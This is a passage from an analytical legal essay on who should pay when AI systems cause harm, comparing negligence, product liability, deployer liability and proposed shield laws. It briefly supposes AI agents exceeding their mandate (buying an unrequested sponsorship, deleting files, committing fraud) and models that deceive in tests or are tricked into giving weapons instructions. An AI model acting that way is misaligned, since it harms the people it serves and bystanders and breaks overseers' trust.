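Where liability depends on fault, Soyer and Tettenborn would ask whether the machine's decision would have been negligent if a person had made it. If so, the firm responsible for the machine would have to pay, without anyone having to find a careless human. Ramakrishnan objects that this comparison fails when most doctors use the same model, because the model's error rate then becomes the normal one. He says it also fails when no human does a comparable job, as in one of his examples, where an AI assistant that runs a smart home accidentally burns it down.

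### Lost money and distress

Negligence law rarely lets an outsider recover a purely financial loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a negligence claim by a lender who had relied on an accountant's careless audit of another business. Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with a stock trader whose parrot escapes and seems to predict the market. The trader owes nothing to anyone who loses money by following the parrot. Under present law, a careless developer whose model commits fraud likewise owes nothing in negligence to outsiders who lose only money.

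Ramakrishnan proposes a duty to take care not to create or release agents that do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a human did them. This is narrower than a general duty to prevent financial loss or distress, which he does not want. A duty covering distress might make a developer liable to users who grieve when it withdraws a chatbot they love, as some did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. A duty to prevent fraud by others might apply to a coding teacher whose pupil uses those skills to commit it.

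His reasons are that developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour, that the public depends on their care, and that a developer makes its agent, whereas a teacher only trains a pupil. He also relies on *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for carelessly supervising an employee who defrauded an outsider. The comparison is imperfect because the bank knew or should have known that this particular employee was a risk, while a developer may know only that its models sometimes deceive people in tests.

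The narrower duty would still exclude ordinary mistakes that cost money, such as a wrong temperature setting that reduces a shop's sales. Ramakrishnan is tempted to extend the duty to cases where an AI agent makes an offer by mistake and a customer relies on it, but he leaves the question open.

Soyer and Tettenborn favour strict liability for death and personal injury, but would leave property damage and financial loss to existing law. They note that insurers bring most property claims after paying the owner. Under their scheme, the owners of the spoiled stock would have to prove negligence in the ordinary way.

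### A non-delegable duty for the deployer

According to Soyer and Tettenborn, a firm is not negligent in English law if it took reasonable care to choose an apparently sound machine and the machine goes wrong. A non-delegable duty like the one in *Burnie* would make a firm that uses another firm's model liable for the developer's carelessness as well as its own.

In the cold-store example, the duty would often make no difference. If the logistics company does not limit the agent's permissions, it is already liable for its own carelessness. If it sets the limits and the developer has no other customers, nobody has been careless. The duty matters when the company has set the limits but the developer should have run the test to protect its other customers too. The 40 firms could then recover from the logistics company, which would have to seek the money from the developer under their contract.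 This would help the firms most if the developer were bankrupt or abroad.

A non-delegable duty would also make the malfunction inference more useful. The 40 firms could argue that the wrong setting showed carelessness by either the developer or the company, without proving which, because the company would have to pay either way.

The main obstacle is that *Burnie* concerned dangerous activities on land. A court might accept that an agent controlling a chemical plant is dangerous enough, but setting the temperature of a cold store is much less like welding beside insulation that burns fiercely.

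### Reasons not to investigate

Ramakrishnan concedes that liability gives developers a reason not to look for dangers in their own models. A safety test may show that a developer was careful, but it may also show that the developer knew about a risk, which could lead to punitive damages. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, advises companies to be cautious about how they discuss their commitment to good practice. Regulators make car and chemical companies test and report, but Ramakrishnan considers the rules for frontier AI much too weak to make developers do the same.

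The requirement to prove causation can favour the riskier way to release a model. If a developer keeps the model on its own computers, its records may show that a hacker used the model. If the developer publishes the weights, victims may never be able to prove which model the hacker used. Strict liability would not solve this problem. Under negligence, the developer at least has to consider that a jury might find the open release careless.

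Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a liable developer that had not looked for the harm and disclosed it, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for failing to hire them. Developers could also face penalties for leaving out a safety measure that a comparable developer used, if that measure might plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. A similar penalty would have helped farmers whose crops burned because a railway had not fitted a smokebox that other companies used.

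He doubts that these changes would be enough. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. He now thinks they are appearing, and calls liability on its own "actively perverse" in some respects. He wants the law to require developers to investigate the risks of their models, and to let independent experts or officials check, before anyone is hurt, that they do.

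## The case for product liability

The malfunction inference that Ramakrishnan wants to add to negligence already exists in product liability, where an American jury may infer a defect if a product fails in a way that usually means something was wrong with it. Other scholars would apply product liability to AI directly. An outsider would then have to prove that the system was defective, not that somebody at the developer was careless. How much easier this is depends on the kind of defect.

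### Three kinds of defect

The Third Restatement's volume on product liability, published in 1998, recognises manufacturing, design and warning defects.

A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. The maker is liable even if it inspected every bottle carefully, so this is true strict liability. Software rarely has such defects because all the copies are the same. A claimant could argue that a model departs from its design whenever it breaks the rules its developer wrote for it. The developer would reply that it designed a model that usually follows the rules, and that every copy sometimes breaks them.

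A *design defect* is a fault in a product's plan, so every copy has it. Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a design is defective if it makes the product more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test works well for a parked car that catches fire but less well for AI, because people disagree about how reliable a chatbot should be, and an outsider harmed by the system is not its consumer.

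Under the *risk-utility test*, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its advantages. The Restatement's version requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger, which makes the test close to the Hand formula. In the cold-store example, the alternative would be the model as corrected after the developer's $300,000 test. The agent would be defective in the same cases where the developer would be careless to skip that test, so the 40 firms would do no better than they would under negligence.

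The alternative-design requirement also creates the same difficulty the claimant faced in *Port-Glasgow and Newark Sailcloth v Caledonian Railway*, where only the railways could run the necessary trials. Someone suing a developer might have to show that a differently trained model would have been safer and nearly as useful, without being able to train one. Not every state has this requirement; Florida's highest court rejected it in 2015.

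A *warning defect* is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable danger. Outsiders never see the warnings, but a warning may protect them by changing what the user does. The developer could have told the logistics company to limit the agent's permissions. Adding that instruction would have cost almost nothing, and a company that followed it would have halved the chance of spoiled stock. If the developer left it out, a warning defect is probably the easiest product claim for the 40 firms to make.

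### Bystanders and the maker's knowledge

In the nineteenth century, a person hurt by a defective product usually could not sue the maker unless the two had a contract. American courts abandoned that rule for negligence after *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a case about a car wheel that collapsed, and from the 1960s they began to hold makers strictly liable. They then had to decide whether people who never bought or used the product could sue. In *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976), a contractor's road grader reversed over a pedestrian, and her husband sued the manufacturer over the grader's blind spot and lack of a warning signal. Florida's highest court allowed strict liability claims for foreseeable bystanders. An outsider hurt by an AI system is in the same position as the pedestrian.

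In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), Catherine Sharkey argues for applying product liability to AI, starting from the example of medical devices, which American law regulates through both federal approval and product liability suits. A device that keeps learning after approval may develop faults that did not appear in the trials, and lawsuits can bring out information about those faults for regulators to use. Supporters of product liability add that the maker knows the design best, can correct it for every customer at once and can include the cost of injuries in the price.

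The case for product liability is strongest for systems with one job. Ramakrishnan notes that most legal scholarship on AI liability concerns narrow models, such as those in self-driving cars and medical devices. A court can ask whether another design would have read X-rays more accurately. With a general-purpose model, a change that protects one group of people may make the model worse for many others, and the court would have to weigh all these effects. Ramakrishnan also objects that product liability focuses on the product instead of the maker's procedures, and that it gives special weight to consumers' interests. Outsiders have reason to worry about the weight given to consumers, since a customer might prefer a fast and slightly reckless agent if somebody else bears the losses.

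### Garcia v. Character Technologies

None of this helps a claimant if software is not a product. A federal trial court in Florida faced that question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted to it and that it caused his suicide in February 2024. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked before and after running the company. Sewell was a user, but the question of whether the app was a product would be the same if the victim had been someone who had never used it.

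The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service rather than a product. Florida's rule on strict product liability gives only tangible examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, so Judge Anne Conway looked at how other courts had dealt with software. Those courts had generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. A mother whose son was stabbed by someone who had played a violent video game lost her product claim because the harm came from the game's ideas. Courts disagreed about social media, with a California state court finding Facebook more like a service and a federal court in the same state allowing product claims about how such platforms function.

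In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), the closest case for outsiders, a claimant hit by a Lyft driver argued that the design of Lyft's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial judge treated the app as a product.

Judge Conway held in May 2025 that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia complained that the app's design lacked age checks and a way to report problems, and that it included human mannerisms such as stuttering. She also complained about what the characters had said about sex and suicide. Conway thought the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible.

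This distinction would help some outsiders more than others. A wrong temperature setting controls a machine and doesn't express an idea in the ordinary sense. But the owner of the emptied cryptocurrency wallet lost money because of what the coding tutor taught the thief, which looks much more like the contents of a textbook.

Conway also allowed Garcia's claim that Google had made a component of the app. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially took part in integrating it into a product that became defective as a result. Garcia alleged that the underlying model originated at Google and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing services. Conway said it would not have been enough to allege that the company behind the app had used similar technology that Google had made public.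 A developer that works closely with the firms building on its model could therefore face the same claim.

At this stage Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Garcia, Character Technologies and Google settled on undisclosed terms in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeal court reviewed the ruling. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the case as confirmation that courts are extending design-based claims from social media to chatbots. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that such early wins may give claimants false hope. The warning is fair because one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

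### The European directive

The European Parliament and Council's 2024 *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853), which replaces a 1985 directive, defines software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. Its preamble counts providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Information is still not a product under the directive, so the new rules would probably not help the wallet's owner either.

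Under the directive, which does not use the three American categories, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must ask what the public at large is entitled to expect, which suits outsiders better than a test based on consumers' expectations. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

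The injured person can sue both the maker of the finished product and the maker of a defective component in it, and can recover the whole loss from either (*joint and several liability*). heise's *Software providers beware* points out that a software maker is liable even without a contract with the injured person. A firm that puts its own name on somebody else's product also counts as its manufacturer, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to companies that sell AI agents under their own brands. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as many AI developers are, the importer is liable too.

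A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service commercially, counts as a manufacturer itself. Where safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. The university that retrained a model to diagnose rare diseases might meet both conditions. It could escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part that its training had not affected, but this would be difficult because training can change many parts of a model's behaviour at once.

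A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software or updates still under its control, or from a failure to supply updates needed for safety. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers therefore stays responsible for later versions. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reaches the market, compared with five years for published weights in the Future of Life Institute's model bill.

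**Proof.** The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once he has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence, and a court can protect its trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant does not disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage;
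- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use;
- the case is so complex that proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The court may also have to presume the causal link. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. One example of excessive difficulty in the preamble is a claim that would require explaining the inner workings of an AI system. Under the preamble, the claimant should not have to explain why those workings make proof hard. Such a rule could have helped the landowners who lost to the railways' engineers.

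**The defence of undiscoverable defects.** Under the *development-risk defence*, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. This defence brings back some of the uncertainty of negligence, because a developer can argue that nobody knew how to find a particular flaw in its model. The claimant can reply that everybody knows models behave unexpectedly. Courts will have to decide whether knowing about this general weakness counts as discovering the defect.

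Only human beings can claim under the directive, though an insurer that has paid an injured person can take over the claim. The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It excludes pure economic loss and damage to property used only for work. Neither a contract nor national law may cap compensation.

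The 40 firms with stock in the cold stores would get nothing under the directive because they are companies. If a wrong setting went unnoticed and somebody became ill from eating the food, that person could claim. If the logistics company had built the agent for its own use, it might be liable alongside the developer, because the directive counts such a firm as a manufacturer.

### National laws and the withdrawn directive

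The EU's new product liability directive will cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Member states have to write the directive into national law, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia as finished and twelve more states as having draft laws. Germany, one of the twelve, passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). By 4 December, Austria's government had consulted on a draft but had not sent a bill to parliament, as Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

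The delay matters to injured people because a directive binds states, not private firms. An Austrian hurt by a defective chatbot could not sue its developer under the directive, and would have to rely on the old national law or claim against the state for its delay. National laws may also differ, even though states may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive unless it allows them to be. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes drafts that diverge on the development-risk defence, non-material damage and disclosure.

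Member states can still impose liability on grounds other than a defect. The preamble mentions strict liability for operators who use genetically engineered organisms. A member state could therefore probably adopt a rule like the Future of Life Institute's for frontier developers.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. Companies could have used it, so it might have helped the 40 firms. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

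Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development as well as finished products. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Her answer does not address compensation. The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but it does not give an injured outsider a claim for damages.

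### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express promise about the product, and supplying a system in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition. A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and it has not become law.

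Two of the bill's four grounds for liability depend on reasonable care, so many claims under it would in effect be negligence claims. The bill's main benefit would be to stop defendants from arguing that software is a service rather than a product.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) opposes special statutes for new technologies, arguing that general tort law can already deal with AI and that early legislation fixes answers too soon and favours large companies. *Garcia* gives this view some support, because Conway relied on ordinary product law. But an outsider in another state cannot know whether a judge there would agree with her. His objection also has less force against the AI LEAD Act than against most technology statutes, since the bill largely applies existing product rules to AI.

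### Where product liability stops

The European directive closes some of the gaps that Ramakrishnan finds in American product liability. It covers products that a business supplies free of charge. It also covers products that a business makes for itself, once it first uses them commercially in the EU, which could include some internal use of AI. But a developer would not be liable if it proved that someone had stolen the model before release.

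Free release creates a larger gap. The European Parliament and Council exempted free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially, to avoid discouraging research. The exemption ends if the supplier charges for the software or collects personal data for purposes other than improving its security or compatibility. The directive does not mention model weights, and courts will have to decide whether the exemption covers weights published under a licence that forbids some uses, or published to attract customers to the developer's paid services.

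If a company builds an exempt model into its own product, the company is liable for the model's defects and the model's developer is not. If a private person downloads the model, removes its safeguards and hurts a stranger, there may be no manufacturer to sue, because the person who changed the model did not act commercially and the developer can rely on the exemption. Under the *ignis suus* rule for fires, the stranger could at least have sued the person who let the fire escape.

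The directive does not cover the loss of data used for business, even if the data is also used privately. If an agent deletes a freelance photographer's only copies of a client's wedding pictures, she cannot claim for them. If it also ruins her laptop, which she uses both at home and at work, she can claim for the laptop. Parliament and the Council excluded business data partly to prevent too many lawsuits. The exclusion leaves out many of the losses that AI agents are most likely to cause, because businesses give them access to this kind of data.

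### Defective things and dangerous things

Someone suing over a product has to show that it was defective, which neither *ignis suus* nor *Rylands v Fletcher* required. A fire can burn a neighbour's house without any defect. Similarly, a coding tutor that teaches well is not defective merely because one pupil becomes a thief. Strict liability for dangerous activities could still cover harm from a model that has no defect.

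Product liability is also wider because it covers defects in ordinary products, such as chairs, and not only in unusual or exceptionally dangerous ones. The number of people who use AI makes it harder to call AI abnormally dangerous, but no harder to call a particular system defective. Product liability also does not require anything to escape from the defendant's land.

*Rylands* and product liability can lead to different results for the same accident, as the fire at Mark Stannard's tyre workshop shows. Stannard's tyres were not defective, and the Court of Appeal held that they were not dangerous enough for *Rylands*. But an electrical fault had started the fire, which destroyed Robert Gore's business premises. If Gore could have traced the fire to a defective appliance, he could have sued the manufacturer under American law without proving negligence. He could not have done so under British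 product liability law, which covers property damage only when the property is meant for private use.

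## The case for placing liability on deployers and users

Some writers argue that the firm or person that decides how to use a general-purpose AI model should pay when that use hurts somebody, and that the model's developer usually should not. Similarly, Robert Gore sued the man who had stacked 3,000 tyres next door rather than the firms that had made them.

### The party that chose the use

The logistics company in the cold-store example decided to let an agent set the temperatures, and the developer may not know. The company knows what the stock is worth and which settings would ruin it. For $50,000 a year, a sixth of the cost of the developer's test, it can limit what the agent may change, and it can switch the agent off if something looks wrong. It can also insure fairly easily, because the risk is $12 million of food in known buildings, whereas an insurer covering the developer would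 have to price every possible use of the model. The old law of fire similarly made a householder pay for fires his guests caused, since he decided who came into the house.

Placing liability on deployers can also influence developers through prices. Suppose two such logistics companies have limited their agents' permissions, and each must pay for spoiled stock even if it was careful. A tested model would save each company $180,000 a year in expected damages. The developer could run its $300,000 test, charge each company $150,000 more, and leave both companies better off. But this works only if customers can tell whether a model has been tested, and they often can't.

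### Motors, blenders and bombs

The AI researcher Andrew Ng made the best-known version of the argument while opposing SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the most powerful models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024), he compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argues that if the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. Ng concludes that governments should regulate applications, whose risks they can assess, rather than the underlying technology. He was writing about regulation as well as liability, but his reasoning also applies to the question of who should pay for harm.

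The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also objected to SB 1047 because developers cannot predict every use of their models. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that her description did not match the bill as he understood it. Ng's example has a similar weakness, since SB 1047 did not impose strict liability and few people propose making developers pay for every harmful use.

Ordinary tort law treats tools much as Ng suggests. Shrestha, in *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?*, gives the example of a driver who speeds, crashes and cannot blame the car's maker. A maker can also escape liability when a user tampers with a machine's safety features, even if the tampering was foreseeable. But a motor maker is liable if the motor itself is defective, so the comparison doesn't excuse a developer whose model is badly made.

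A model also differs from a motor in that its developer can keep control of it after the sale. Ng's comparison fits models with published weights better, but a user who misuses one may be unable to pay for the harm.

AI systems also differ from motors in that they can choose what to do. The man who asked an agent for a speaking slot at Davos did not ask it to buy a sponsorship. For harm that comes from a system's own judgment, Shrestha would have courts consider whether the manufacturer or the user had more influence over the decision.

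### Answering for an agent as for an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer chose and supervised that person carefully. Lior and other scholars have proposed similar rules for AI. If a system did something that would be negligent or otherwise wrongful if a human did it, the user or developer behind it would have to pay.

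In the cold-store case, this rule would make the logistics company pay for the harm caused by a setting that no careful human dispatcher would have sent, even if the company had limited the agent's permissions. The company might object that it had bought a service, and that a firm is not normally liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but it gave the agent its daily instructions, as an employer would.

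Ramakrishnan has several objections to the proposal. An employer is not liable for harm an employee causes while pursuing unrelated business. Likewise, if a user sends an agent to buy party supplies and on the way it defrauds a stranger in a conversation unrelated to the party, nobody would be vicariously liable under ordinary principles. A developer would also avoid vicarious liability once somebody else had downloaded its model, just as a charity that trains a young man for work is not liable for what he does in a later job.

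His deeper objection is that the rule tests whether the model was careless, when the important question is whether the firm was. He imagines a user who obtains instructions for a chemical weapon by pretending to work on a defence against it. The model may have been as careful as a sensible person would be, while the developer carelessly failed to monitor for such requests. In another example, a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If it made up the answer, a court might call the model negligent. If it reasonably relied on a faulty database that the developer supplied, the model was not negligent, although the developer may have been.

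The rule could also distort developers' choices of safeguards. A developer might train its model to refuse suspicious requests, or check users' identities and let the model help approved users freely. Even if the identity checks prevented more harm, the developer would have some reason to prefer refusals, because a model that helped a suspicious-looking user could count as careless.

These objections mostly concern developers and are weaker against deployers. If a company downloads a model and puts it to work, the model is plainly acting for that company. The problem of unrelated wrongs remains, and it is still hard to decide what counts as careless for a machine that does a job no human does. A deployer could be vicariously liable while the developer remained liable for its own negligence, so a finding that the model had behaved sensibly would not excuse a careless developer.

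Ramakrishnan accepts that vicarious liability has one significant advantage over negligence law, since it covers some losses that negligence law ignores. Employers are liable for an employee's fraud even when the victim has lost only money. He also imagines a shop that uses an AI system to lock the doors and hold suspected shoplifters. If it detains an innocent customer, she has no negligence claim against the developer, because the law imposes no duty to take care not to imprison people accidentally. Treating the system as the shop's employee would let her recover damages from the shop.

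### California's rule on autonomous AI

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral. When he asked for the money, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay, reasoning that a company is responsible for what its website tells people, whether through a chatbot or a fixed page.

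California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as Civil Code section 1714.46, stops defendants from blaming an AI system for acting on its own.

AB 316 has a modest effect. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), written while the bill was before the Senate, found no case in which the defence that the bill forbids had succeeded, and noted that claimants would still have to prove every part of their case. Business groups feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how the AI behaved. The final text lets defendants bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer may therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its model did, which is close to the forbidden defence.

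AB 316 also does not allocate liability among the firms in the chain. In the cold-store case, neither the developer nor the logistics company could blame the agent, but each could still blame the other.

### Contracts between the firms

Firms usually agree in advance, by contract, how to divide such losses. Dean Ball, an American policy writer, would rely much more on these contracts and much less on tort law. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025), he argues that American judges and scholars expanded liability in the mid-twentieth century to make companies invest in safety, and that this failed. Vaccine makers left the American market, and towns and daycare centres struggled to afford insurance.

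Ball also cites the case of a school groundskeeper who blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer. A jury awarded him $289 million, later cut to $21 million, although the federal regulator considered the chemical unlikely to cause cancer. The example is less clear than Ball suggests, because the World Health Organization's cancer research agency had classified the chemical as a probable cause in 2015. Some of his other evidence, such as doctors' rising insurance premiums, concerns malpractice suits and has little to do with strict product liability. His doubts about juries still apply to AI, since jurors would have to judge technical choices that experts dispute.

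In Hyperdimensional's second essay on the subject, Ball suggests that AI systems could negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent. A developer might promise to cover a florist's losses generously and a hospital's much less so. Contracts could include compensation for third parties, and legislators could set minimum terms. In exchange, developers would receive a shield against tort claims and would have to publish basic information about their models. Ball does not think the scheme could deal with catastrophes, for which he considers collective insurance or technical standards.

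Present-day software contracts are less generous. Ball describes two common clauses:

- A *disclaimer* limits what the customer can claim from the supplier. Most software comes "as is", with the supplier disclaiming all liability.
- An *indemnity* is a promise to reimburse somebody else's losses. Cloud companies often give their customers indemnities for low-risk uses, but a developer with more bargaining power can demand one from its customer instead.

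Suppose a court orders the developer to pay $9 million to the 40 firms whose stock spoiled. If the logistics company has agreed to indemnify the developer, it must repay the $9 million, even if the developer was mainly at fault. If the logistics company cannot pay, the developer bears the loss. Either way, the 40 firms keep their claim, but a developer that expects a customer to repay it has less reason to run the $300,000 test. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would cancel such indemnities for this reason.

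The 40 firms keep their claim because it does not depend on the contract. According to an explainer on the legal site Lawfare, a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk. People can sometimes waive that protection by agreement, but two companies cannot waive it for a third. California's highest court went further in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company* (1964), holding that a car dealer could not use its sales contract to avoid strict liability, even to its own customer. An Illinois bill of February 2026, the *Chatbot Response Liability Act*, would stop businesses from disclaiming liability when their chatbots' bad information harms a user or anyone else.

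A reader of Ball's second essay made the main objection to his scheme. Bystanders don't have to sign a contract with an AI company about injuries they might suffer, and the terms they would accept depend on what they could claim without one. If a developer is careless and the victim is blameless, the law must still assign the loss to one of them. Ball's tort shield would leave it with the victim unless the two firms chose to provide for the victim or legislators required them to.

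### Shields in return for disclosure

Several bills would give developers a shield of this kind. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in June 2025. It concerns AI used by licensed professionals, such as doctors and engineers, in work for their clients. A developer would be immune from civil liability for the system's errors if it met these conditions:

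- It publishes a model card, which describes the system's training data, test results, uses and limits.
- It publishes the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, leaving out only trade secrets unrelated to safety.
- It tells professionals clearly about known failures and suitable uses.

The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure, and would lose its immunity if a late update caused harm. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and people could still sue for fraud. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

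The argument for deployer liability is most persuasive when the deployer is a professional, and the bill's findings stress that professionals have a duty to understand their tools. But suppose an engineer reasonably relies on an AI system's calculation and a footbridge collapses on a passer-by. If the developer was careless but not reckless, the passer-by would have no claim against the engineer or the developer.

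Under the Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill that OpenAI supported in April 2026, a frontier developer would not be liable for some harms that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people or cause $1 billion of property damage. The bill covers cases where a model helped somebody make or use a weapon of mass destruction, or acted without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. The developer would be protected only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety plan and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a summary of its test results. The protection would not depend on following the plan after release, when much of the monitoring would happen.

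OpenAI argued that the approach in Illinois's SB3444 would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Lior told Munis that the bill set the bar very low, because liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on the defendant's state of mind. The Senate extended the committee deadline several times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

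A milder California bill, SB 813, would have courts presume that a developer was not liable if a state-approved private body had certified its AI. The claimant could rebut the presumption. The bill was before a Senate committee in June 2025.

Congress could also shield developers indirectly by overriding state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later proposed to make suing developers easier. Such a law would hurt outsiders most if courts read it as covering ordinary negligence claims as well as state AI statutes. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September 2026 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

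### A better bargain than the railways gave?

The railways' defence of statutory authority was also a shield that lawmakers gave to a useful and dangerous industry.

| Shield | What the public receives | Claims that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory authority | A railway | Negligence |
| RISE Act | Published information about the system and its failures | Recklessness, wilful misconduct and fraud |
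| Illinois bill | A safety plan and a summary of test results | Intentional or reckless harm, and any harm outside the bill's definition |
| California's SB 813 | Certification by an approved private body | Any claim, if the claimant rebuts the presumption |

The AI bills require more disclosure than Parliament required of the railways, which did not have to publish what they knew about spark arrestors. Something like a model card might have helped the landowners who sued them. Under the RISE Act, however, a model card would mostly help people sue a professional who had ignored a published warning, since they could no longer sue the developer for carelessness.

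The RISE Act and the Illinois bill would take more from injured people than statutory authority did, because a railway still had to pay for harm it caused carelessly. A careful AI developer already owes nothing in negligence, so the bills' main legal effect would be to protect careless ones. Supporters can fairly reply that the bills would also spare careful developers expensive trials and mistaken verdicts. California's SB 813 would give careful developers some of that protection without barring a claimant who could prove carelessness.

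## Whether a later person's act ends the developer's liability

A careless developer may owe nothing if someone else's act came between its carelessness and the harm. People who favour deployer liability would usually make the person who chose how to use the system pay. Ramakrishnan would also hold the developer liable if it should have guarded against what that person did. The same question arises under strict liability, because a householder under the old custom about fire, or a landowner under *Rylands*, could escape liability by showing that a stranger was to blame. American judges developed much of the modern law on this question in cases about fires that spread between buildings.

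### A house 130 feet away

On 15 July 1854 the New York Central Railroad, through bad management or a defect in one of its engines, set fire to its own woodshed in Syracuse. Heat and sparks from the shed burned down a house 130 feet away, and several other houses also burned. In *Ryan v. New York Central R.R. Co* (1866), Hunt, writing for New York's highest court, held that the railroad owed the owner of the house nothing, even though it had been careless.

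Judge Hunt accepted that a railway must pay for a building its sparks land on, because anyone would expect that building to burn. He thought the spread to a second building was different, since it depended on the heat, the weather, the wind and what the neighbouring houses were made of, none of which the railway controlled. He imagined a fire passing from A's house to B's and eventually to Z's, and saw no principle for compensating the early victims but not the late ones.

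He also reasoned that a man could insure his own house but not his neighbour's, in which he had no insurable interest, so he could not protect himself against having to pay for a whole town. He concluded that each owner should insure against his neighbours' fires. Missouri's legislature removed this obstacle to insurance for railways in 1887 by giving them an insurable interest in the property along their lines.

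In *Fent v. Toledo, Peoria & Warsaw Railway Co* (1871), the Illinois Supreme Court refused to follow *Ryan*, decided five years earlier. In dry, windy weather, a locomotive had thrown unusually large cinders over the village of Fairbury. They set fire to a warehouse by the track, and the fire spread to the plaintiffs' building about 200 feet away. The railway did not dispute its carelessness and argued only that its cinders had not started the second fire directly.

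Chief Justice Lawrence answered *Ryan* with the example of a forty-acre field that burns completely. A single owner recovers for all of it. If two people own twenty acres each, the one farther from the track recovers nothing under *Ryan*, although the fire and the carelessness are the same. Lawrence would ask whether a reasonable person, knowing the conditions at the time of the careless act, could have anticipated the loss. If so, it would not matter whether a house was the first to burn or the tenth. But if a high wind rose afterwards and carried burning material to a place that would otherwise have been safe, the loss might be too remote.

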